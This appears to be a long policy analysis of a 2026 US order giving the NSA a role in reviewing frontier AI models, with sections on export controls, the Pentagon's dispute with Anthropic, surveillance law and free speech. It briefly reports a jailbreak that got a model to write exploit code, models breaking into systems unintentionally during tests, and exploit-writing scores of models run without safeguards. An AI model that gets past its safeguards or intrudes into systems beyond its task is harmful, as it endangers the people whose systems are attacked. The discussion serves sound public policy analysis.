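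The NSA has a better reason for secrecy this time. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, but a published test soon loses its value because developers can train their models on the answers. Models are also easier to check than standards in one way, because once Heron is on sale, other researchers can measure its hacking skill with their own tasks. If the NSA's designations were public, those researchers could notice if the agency had labelled Heron and passed over a more dangerous competitor.

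Coppersmith published the reasons for the S-boxes 17 years after the government adopted DES, and the explanation of the seeds took 26 years. Both explanations still mattered because people use encryption standards for decades. A frontier model may be out of date within a year, so a correction that arrived even two years late would be of little use to Heron's developer.

The 1987 Act also suggests that moving the decision to a civilian agency would not be enough. In the 1970s the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, agreed to let the NSA review grant proposals on encryption because it believed that no one else in government was competent to do so. NIST had legal authority over standards after 1987, but it still relied on the NSA's experts and adopted Dual EC in 2006. After the scandal, an outside committee told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could assess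 the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. CAISI would need to hire experts in the same way before it could take over designating models.

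## Can a developer refuse the review?

A developer can legally refuse the review. The June order describes it as voluntary, and section 3(c) rules out using that section to create a licence. But within a month of the signing, the government had used other powers and informal requests to force Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuade OpenAI to limit a launch. A developer that wants to refuse therefore has to consider those powers and requests as well as the order.

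### The label and the model

Although a developer can refuse to hand over a model, it can't refuse the label, as Christopher Koopman complained. According to Breaking Defense, he added that the NSA decides using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

If Northmoor, the invented developer of Heron, refuses the review, the NSA will probably have to wait until Heron goes on sale to test and label it. By then it is too late to ask for early access. Under the order alone, Northmoor would therefore lose little by refusing, except the chance to hear about a problem in private.

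The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes tend to become expected standards once enough companies join, and that companies that stay out may damage their reputations. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) describes a precedent in cybersecurity, where companies first cooperated on disclosing software flaws by choice, and the practice gained force when insurers, auditors and government buyers began to expect it. This kind of pressure takes years to build, much longer than the ten days the government took to act against Anthropic.

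### The export directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm that Friday, it received a government letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

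The directive could apply to people in San Francisco because US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, wherever that person is. It did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same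 demonstration.

If those tests are right, the jailbreak was a poor reason to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic was defending its own model, but anyone with the Amazon report could check the result. The jailbreak may not have been the only reason, though. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* relays a report of a second concern, that people in China had gained access, which Anthropic's tests wouldn't address.

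Cooperating before the launch had not protected Anthropic. In the weeks before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Joining the review would be a similar kind of cooperation, so it may not keep a developer out of trouble later.

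The withdrawal also interrupted the government's own work. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites a US official's account, posted by a journalist, that the NSA's red teams could no longer use Mythos. These teams attack government networks to find weaknesses, and they were permitted to use the model through Project Glasswing. The agency may still have had earlier versions under other agreements. The interruption suggests the departments had not coordinated well.

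Commerce eased the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The term "Covered Models" in his letter was not the NSA's designation under the June order, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day, 19 days after the earlier letter arrived.

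By then Anthropic had changed the product by training a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless requests from programmers. On the day the controls ended, it also promised to give government testers expanded early access to future models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to lend them staff and computing power. Anthropic presented this partly as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, and there is no public evidence that officials demanded it in return for lifting the controls. But Anthropic's main product had just been off the market for almost three weeks, so it was not in a good position to refuse such a demand.

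### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices, ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

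OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, about two weeks before the public release. Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the partners, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* describes case-by-case approval. The difference matters because a company that needs approval for each customer is asking for permission, not just keeping officials informed.

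Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its own case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI had been showing officials GPT-5.6 for about a month, and one of Axios' sources said this began before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution, since it considered the model its strongest yet for cybersecurity.

But OpenAI also disliked the arrangement. It wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders. It agreed because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. That was a sensible reason, but it suggests that OpenAI expected a refusal to delay the release. Everyone involved had just seen what Commerce could do, though nobody can know what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused.

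Neither case followed the procedure in the June order. Commerce, which has only an advisory role under the order, stopped Anthropic, and two White House offices made the request to OpenAI. The NSA and the Treasury formally have the leading roles, but a developer that satisfies them could still run into problems with another part of the government.

### Contracts and customers

The government is also a large customer, and as a buyer it can set conditions that it could not impose as a regulator. For example, it could buy only models that its staff had tested before release. A developer could refuse and sell only to other customers, but the loss would be serious for a company with large federal contracts. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told SecureWorld that it was unresolved whether Congress would eventually tie the review to contracts or export approvals. Without such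 a link, he argued, voluntary review doesn't determine who can enter the market.

The choice of trusted partners could put pressure on developers through their customers. Ropes & Gray expects a tiered system in which some companies get the most capable models before others. If banks come to value early access, they may prefer a developer whose models reach them through the government's programme. Northmoor might then join to keep its customers, even if no official had threatened it. This pressure is fairly weak as long as the developer can choose its own early customers, but would be much stronger if officials had to approve them, as they reportedly did with GPT-5.6.

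### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The government's harshest use of its buying power began before the June order and concerned a different kind of refusal. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials can use to exclude a supplier whose products might expose the government to sabotage or spying.

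According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts, which reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the first designation on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reported. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after designating it, which was hard to reconcile with a "genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

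The second designation rested on a 2018 law about the security of government technology, which covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), with one of the three judges dissenting. The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute over an overseas military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

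The two courts also understood the government's motive differently. Lin thought the government was punishing a critic, which it may not do. The D.C. Circuit thought the government was dropping a supplier that had refused a contract term the department considered essential, as a buyer is normally free to do.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands. The government was also expected to appeal Lin's decision.

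This dispute affects what a developer might risk by refusing pre-release review, though it was not about such review. Anthropic argues that the appeals court's decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The industry association CCIA similarly warns of more uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

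If Northmoor refused a review, the Pentagon might try to use the 2018 law against it, arguing that it can't rely on a model it was not allowed to test. This argument seems weaker than the one it made about Claude, where it could point to tasks the model had refused. The law also requires the department to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and not buying Heron would usually be such a measure. Even if the Pentagon won, it could exclude Heron only from its own systems and its contractors' work for it, so Northmoor could still sell to the public.

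### Is this licensing without a law?

Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. No law requires a developer to get permission to release a model, but Conner argues that the events of June made it necessary in practice. Commerce showed that it could take a leading model off the market within hours, without a published standard. Two weeks later, OpenAI let officials influence when and to whom it released GPT-5.6. Any developer with a similar model would now be wise to ask first. The Brennan Center also argues that developers know they could face legal and financial retaliation if they release a model without the government's approval.

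An unofficial licence may also be worse for developers than an official one. Applicants for an ordinary licence usually know the criteria and the deadline, and can appeal a refusal, but Anthropic and OpenAI had none of these protections.

The government's actions differ a good deal in how much choice they leave.

| Government action | Who decides | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Designating a covered frontier model | NSA director | No, but the label imposes no duties |
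| Getting early access under the June order | The developer | Yes |
| Asking for a limited release | White House offices and the developer | Yes, but officials might then use a binding power |
| Barring foreign nationals from a model | Commerce Department | No |
| Excluding a supplier from defense work | Defense secretary | No, but it can go to court |

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that no developer has a general duty to submit a model. Hogue-Spears calls voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress", and sees no obvious basis in existing security laws for forcing a company to hand one over. Even the export directive only restricted who could use Anthropic's models. The pressure also falls on very few companies. Axios' source said that officials stepped in with GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability, so a developer with a weaker model faces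 much less of it. This is a good answer to the claim that the whole industry needs a licence, but the few companies at the frontier still face the pressure.

They can also point out that emergency powers are not new. In 2022, Commerce sent Nvidia a letter restricting sales of its best AI chips to China, weeks before it published general rules. The power to stop a dangerous product is different from licensing every product. For example, US regulators can force a carmaker to recall a car with a serious defect, but the carmaker doesn't need their approval to sell a new model.

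The comparison works fairly well for Fable 5, which was already on sale when officials learned of a supposed defect. Even in that case, the use of the power was new. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described it as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. The comparison works badly for GPT-5.6. Officials asked OpenAI to hold that model back before its launch because of how capable it was, without publicly identifying any defect, which is much closer to a licence than to a recall.

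A third reply is that companies benefit from an early warning. Robert Costello of Merlin Group told SecureWorld that review before release lets the government raise concerns before they become operational problems. Northmoor would rather hear about a jailbreak in March than lose Heron in June. But the fact that a company might want to join doesn't show that it is free to refuse. The benefit also depends on officials raising their concerns during the review and keeping to the outcome afterwards, and Anthropic's experience is not encouraging on either point.

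"Licensing" therefore fairly describes how the government treated the most capable models in June and early July 2026, but it overstates the law. The period since the August framework is harder to judge because the White House hasn't published the framework. The best test would be a leading developer openly refusing a request to delay and then releasing its model without suffering for it.

### What would a compulsory review need?

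The review would still not be compulsory if Trump deleted section 3(c). A president can give orders to officials, but needs authority from a law or the Constitution to impose a duty on private companies. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, when it stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War.

Existing laws support parts of a compulsory system. The Defense Production Act gives the president some control over industry for national defence. President Biden's 2023 AI order used it to require developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests, but not to hand over the models. Export law can restrict foreign users, and purchasing rules can bind companies that sell to the government. Officials might try to stretch one of these laws into a general duty to undergo review, but since 2022 the Supreme Court has explicitly required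 clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic and political importance. Deciding which AI models Americans may buy would probably count as such a question.

A general duty would therefore almost certainly need a new law. The Brennan Center argues that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. The law would have to define which models companies must submit, and to whom. It would also have to set a deadline for the reviewers, grounds for blocking a release, penalties, and a way to appeal. Constitutional limits on regulating speech would apply. Some members of Congress have proposed compulsory testing.

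Anthropic supports part of this idea. Its statement on the June directive said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Smaller developers may be less enthusiastic, because they can't afford the necessary lawyers and testers as easily as a large developer can. OpenAI made a more modest request for a "repeatable process" developed with the administration.

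### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document that asks each company building frontier models to set up four layers of control:

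- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord covers more risks than the June order, including biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity. It also asks companies to make sure their models don't break into systems unintentionally, as several models did during tests that summer. But it creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn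 the measures into law.

As Mascellino describes it, the accord gives no role to the NSA, the Treasury or any other agency. If an auditor found that Heron could break into hospitals, the report would go to Northmoor's board, and the four layers wouldn't require the board to tell the government. A company could keep every promise in the accord and still refuse to show the NSA an unreleased model. It might also invite CAISI, a civilian agency, to be its outside evaluator, since the published description doesn't rule that out. CAISI would then have a regular part in the checks.

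## What are the risks to privacy and free speech?

The June order lets the NSA test models but doesn't give it users' conversations. People in this debate often conflate access to a model, access to its training data, and access to what users type into it. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) covers only access to models and doesn't mention training data or conversations.

| What the government gets | In the June order? | What it could reveal about a person |
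|---|---|---|
| The model | Yes | Usually little, though it may repeat details it has memorised |
| The training data | Not mentioned | Anything about them in the web pages, books and other text the developer collected |
| Users' conversations | Not mentioned | Whatever they typed, such as symptoms, debts or legal troubles |

A model can memorise parts of its training data, though it doesn't hold a searchable copy. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to repeat real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Government testers may also have a version without safeguards, which will respond to questions about a private person that the public version would refuse. The answer might be invented, though, and an intelligence agency has much better ways to find someone's address.

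Users' conversations reveal far more, but a model still under review has few or no customers. Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, could repeat what people told its predecessors only if its developer, Northmoor, had trained it on those chats.

Users' conversations are more likely to reach the NSA under Memorandum 11, the June White House directive for security agencies to adopt AI models quickly. It also directs the NSA and other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' models, including from "malicious distillation attacks", in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. The partners may share threat intelligence, and a company describing an attack might well include the suspects' account details and prompts. If it suspected the wrong customer, an innocent person's chats could end up with the NSA.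 The memorandum has no specific rule on how much of a conversation a company may share.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the June order for treating data almost entirely as something criminals steal. The order doesn't address the scraping of personal information to train models, what those models can infer about people, or what the NSA's access to them means for privacy. She is right about the omissions. She also worries that the government gets privileged access to systems trained on ordinary people's data, but this is less convincing because the public usually gets the same model soon afterwards. The bigger danger is that the NSA will use a model to read data it already has.

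### The law that limits the NSA

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant from a judge to search someone's home or papers. The amendment normally doesn't protect foreigners abroad. Courts recognise an exception to the warrant rule for foreign intelligence, but a search must still be reasonable.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by getting months of a man's phone location records without a warrant, even though a phone company held the records. The Court reasoned that such records reveal a person's family, political and religious ties as well as their movements. The Court hasn't decided whether the same reasoning applies when AI combines scattered, individually harmless records into a picture of someone's life, a question raised in Just Security's *Claude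 and the Constitution*.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets the NSA collect the messages of targeted foreigners abroad by compelling American companies to help. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the procedures once a year but doesn't approve each target. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to an official estimate cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the NSA gets the American's messages too.

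Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the June order, but surveillance under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing authorisations remain valid until their own end dates. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, so the NSA can continue collecting until 17 March 2027. After that, without a new law, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target.

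In November, intelligence chiefs asked Congress to restore Section 702. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the top Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to restore it before the new Congress arrived. Senator Ron Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms. As of 18 November, negotiators hadn't settled whether to include it in the annual defence bill.

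Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, covers spying outside the United States. No court supervises this spying, and agencies can collect communications in bulk without choosing a target. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) gives the example of SOMALGET, a programme that recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. The executive branch writes the privacy rules for this data and can change them.

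### Do these laws cover a model test?

These laws hardly apply to an ordinary test of Heron. The Fourth Amendment doesn't prevent Northmoor from handing over its own product. The people whose words are in the training data haven't consented, but a tester who asks Heron to break into a practice server isn't searching their papers. Section 702 governs the collection of foreigners' communications, and a hacking test doesn't collect any communications.

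Executive Order 12333 comes closest to addressing the privacy risk, because its rules limit what intelligence agencies may do with information about Americans. Those rules should apply if testers got Heron to recite an American's medical history and saved the result, though a hacking test would be unlikely to produce that kind of output.

The law is stricter about conversations. A federal statute lets customers sue communications companies that improperly disclose their messages, so Northmoor would risk a lawsuit by adding a batch of chats to its handover, even in a voluntary review. It is less certain that a chatbot company counts as a communications provider under that statute. If such a company also counts as one under Section 702, the NSA could force it to hand over a foreign target's chats, with or without the June order.

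These laws also don't stop the NSA from keeping a model after a test and using it to read intercepted messages. Whether it may do so depends on the unpublished August framework, or on a contract if the government buys the model. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, for example, forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. *Claude and the Constitution* asks what "unconstrained" means. The word implies that some monitoring is allowed.

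### A model that reads intercepted messages

The rules for messages collected under Section 702 also apply to a model that processes them. Before searching the messages, an analyst must have a foreign intelligence purpose, choose terms that aren't too broad and record a factual reason for the search.

In 2023 the surveillance court let the NSA exclude "processing" from its definition of a search. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, explains that processing includes actions a machine starts by itself to label or organise messages, but not showing the messages to a person or using them in an investigation. The court reasoned that sorting messages intrudes little on privacy until someone retrieves them. In 2024 the court approved a CIA tool that analyses data on arrival but returns results only when an analyst asks for them. Most details are secret,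 but the note infers that these systems resemble a search engine built on a language model.

The note defends the court's approach, arguing that the law should be stricter when a system shows someone private information than when it only prepares the information for a later search. Under this rule, a model could read every stored message, as long as nobody saw what it found without a properly justified search.

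*AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* shows why this may not be enough. The special rules for searching for Americans apply when an analyst enters a term such as a name or email address. A language model searches by meaning, so if an analyst asks who is organising a protest, it can return an American's messages even if the analyst never entered that person's name and the messages never use the word "protest". The analyst would still need a foreign intelligence purpose, but the log might not show a search for an American.

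This would also make the official statistics less useful. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The number could stay low while analysts read more Americans' messages than before. The main reform before Congress has the same weakness, since it would require a warrant only for searches that use an American's identifying details.

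AI models may weaken two other protections. Agencies are supposed to delete most information about Americans after five years, but they can keep it if a senior official certifies that it has intelligence value. A model could write thousands of plausible justifications for the official to sign. Agencies also replace Americans' names in reports with labels such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name has to file a request. A model that can compare many reports may work out who USP1 is without leaving a record of a request.

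Courts disagree about whether even an ordinary search for an American needs a warrant. The surveillance court has repeatedly held that it doesn't. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes how a federal district court became the first to rule that it generally does, in a decision that then went to appeal.

CSIS's *Section 702* agrees with the surveillance court that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds. It compares the searches to the FBI getting a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority in a fraud case. But the comparison gives more support to requiring a warrant, because investigators generally need a judge's order to get those returns for a crime unrelated to tax. Congress can therefore restrict searches of information the government already has, whether or not the Constitution requires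 it to.

*AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* recommends that Congress require agencies to disclose how well their models perform and show that the rules on searching, keeping and masking data still work. Senator Adam Schiff proposed a smaller step in April 2026, a bill requiring a report on the use of AI with raw surveillance data. The bill was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the latest action listed in wtfvote.us' *A bill to require a report on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026). Even a short public report would be useful, because outsiders have to guess how the tools work from heavily redacted court opinions.

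### Memorandum 11 and "American citizens"

Memorandum 11 bars security agencies from using AI to censor free speech or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". It also requires them to follow the Constitution and the laws protecting "the privacy of American citizens".

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects to the memorandum's use of the word "citizens". Surveillance law protects "U.S. persons", a term that includes permanent residents as well as citizens. A memorandum can't take away rights granted by a statute or the Constitution, so permanent residents' legal position hasn't changed. But agencies must rewrite their internal policies to fit the memorandum, and an official who copies its wording could leave millions of people out of those policies' protections.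 The White House could fix this by replacing "citizens" with "U.S. persons".

EPIC's other, more important objection is that Memorandum 11 doesn't ban any uses of AI, require extra scrutiny of others or set minimum safeguards. The Biden-era directive it replaced came with a framework that did all three. Memorandum 11 did order officials to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems by early September, along with a classified annex. The policy might restore some of the safeguards, but the public can't check any that are in the annex.

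The ban on unlawful surveillance also does not restrict legal surveillance, which was part of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

### Secrecy, error and human checks

*Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (Guariglia, 2026) presented the Electronic Frontier Foundation's view to a House subcommittee two days after Trump signed the June order. It argued that Americans' privacy had long depended partly on how much work it took to follow one person. A model removes much of that work. For example, it could infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque from their web visits, social media activity and phone's location during services.

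He also warned that secrecy hides mistakes. If a model wrongly links someone to a terrorist group, that person may never learn that a model was involved, and courts and independent auditors may be unable to examine the model. Company secrets make this worse, since a developer may withhold its training data even from the agency using the model.

The government says it will follow the law and have people check its use of AI models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Memorandum 11 describes civil liberties as "non-negotiable". Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that using models would always require a human to "double-, triple-check" that the agency was complying with the law, according to Defense One. The law partly supports this promise for Section 702 data, because the surveillance court's rulings effectively require a person to start and justify each search. No court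 enforces a similar rule for data collected under Executive Order 12333.

Human checks are also hard to sustain when a model produces many results. Suppose a model scans the messages of a million people, 100 of whom are planning attacks, and correctly classifies 99% of the plotters and 99% of the innocent. It will flag 99 plotters and 9,999 innocent people. If an analyst spends 15 minutes on each flag, checking them all will take about 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. Since fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, the analyst may also get used to dismissing them.

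The analysts who check the model's flags may not learn much from experience either, because when a flagged person never carries out an attack, nobody can be sure whether the model was wrong or the person changed their mind. Kosiba's promise would mean more if the NSA published how many flags each analyst handles and how often analysts reject them.

### Free speech and *Bernstein*

A government imposes a prior restraint when it stops someone from publishing, instead of punishing them afterwards. American courts are very suspicious of this, partly because the public can't judge a censor's decision about material it never saw. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article about how hydrogen bombs work. The order lasted until the government dropped the case because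 similar information had appeared elsewhere.

The closest precedent for AI models is *Bernstein v. United States*. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, along with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he would need an arms export licence. He sued in 1995 with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's help. During the case, the government moved most civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules, the same rules it used against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026.

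In 1999 two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein. They reasoned that programmers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that code doesn't lose its protection as speech just because a computer can also run it. They therefore held that the licensing system was a prior restraint and lacked the safeguards that the Supreme Court had required of film censors in 1965. Officials could refuse a licence on vague national security grounds, had no firm deadline for a final decision and didn't have to defend a refusal in court.

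*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests, because it binds no court. The full appeals court withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court did hold in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code as speech.

### Weights, answers and delays

The reasoning in *Bernstein* would protect a paper about Heron, and probably the code Northmoor used to train it. It applies less well to Heron's weights. The panel limited its ruling to source code and didn't decide whether machine-readable programs have the same protection. People can't learn an idea by reading billions of weights, although researchers do study them with special tools.

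Even if weights count as speech, the government might be able to restrict them because of what they do. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the law targeted the program's function. A threshold based on a model's hacking skill also targets function. The question is less pressing for now because the August framework leaves out open-weight models.

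Northmoor might have a better claim about Heron's answers, because they are words that people want to read. The Constitution protects readers as well as speakers, so it may not matter that a model has no rights of its own. The law is unsettled, however. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. A working exploit would be a poor test case because a court could easily see it as a tool. Northmoor would have a much stronger case if officials asked it to change what Heron says about immigration. The June order covers only cyber capabilities, so such a demand would be harder to justify as part of the review.

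Guariglia argued that companies should be free to release models without asking permission, because the government can deal with the risks by securing its own systems. Securing government systems would help, but it wouldn't protect a hospital that hasn't yet installed its patches.

A delay that Northmoor freely accepts isn't a prior restraint, but it's harder to say when a request becomes an order. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that couldn't ban books but sent distributors lists of objectionable ones and told them that it passed such lists to the police. In 2024 the Court confirmed that officials can't use threats against private companies to suppress speech. OpenAI could have cited both cases when the White House asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. But it would have had to show that officials had threatened it, and it described its decision as voluntary.

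The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 resembles the system in *Bernstein* more closely, because it was binding and the letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. The government would reply that it was restricting access to a powerful tool, and that Anthropic could still publish what it liked about its models. A court might not decide who was right until long after such controls had ended, since Bernstein's case lasted eight years and the controls on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks.

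## How much secrecy is justified, and who checks the reviewers?

The June order makes only the review's benchmark secret, but the White House has also withheld the August framework, the names of the trusted partners and its account of the programme's legal authority. It reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its own test results, too. Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since a test is useless once everyone has seen the questions. But several of these secrets would be of little use to a hacker or a foreign spy, and keeping them mostly makes it harder to find out whether the NSA and the Treasury are doing the job properly.

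### What the government could publish

The review produces at least eight kinds of information, and the case for secrecy is different for each.

| Information | Best reason to withhold it | Does the reason hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Developers could train on them, and spies could learn what the NSA knows | Yes |
| Threshold | A developer could tune a model to score just below it | Weakly for the exact figure, not for the kind of skill |
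| Scores | They tell thieves which model is worth stealing | Mostly until release |
| Covered models | The same, and the list may expose an unannounced product | Mostly until release |
| Participating companies | Spies may target them | Barely, as the main ones are well known |
| Trusted partners | The list shows who has a powerful hacking tool | Partly |
| Procedure | It may describe how the government stores models | Only for those details |
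| Legal basis | Lawyers' advice to officials is confidential | For the advice, not for the law |

The case for secret questions is strong enough that critics of the order accept much of it. Hickok notes that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Officials could still publish old tasks once every leading model solves them, as long as the tasks don't reveal an unpatched flaw. But outsiders can't catch mistakes in secret questions the way they did in published encryption standards, so it is more important to be open about everything else.

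Once the questions are secret, hiding the threshold adds little. A developer that learns the passing line is 45% can't do much with that number, because only the government can tell it its score. A description of the skill, such as "can break into a defended company network without human help", would be more useful to honest developers. De Mooy points out that export rules have worked this way for decades. The government published the key lengths and processor speeds that triggered the rules and kept its assessment methods classified. The comparison isn't perfect, since anyone can read a key length off a design, but developers have to measure hacking skill.

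The government has already published the kind of test scores it might be expected to keep secret. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with the best American models, which the testers ran with their safeguards switched off. One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable models wrote exploits that let an attacker run any code for an average of 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 did so for none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the leading American models completed 28.5 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17.

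Anyone who reads that assessment knows roughly how well American models hack without their safeguards, but those models were already on sale. There is more reason for secrecy before a release, because thieves could learn from a high score that a company's servers hold something worth stealing, and because the model may have found flaws that nobody has patched yet. Both reasons weaken within months. If the NSA keeps its list of covered models secret after that, it mainly prevents people from asking why it labelled one company's model and not another's.

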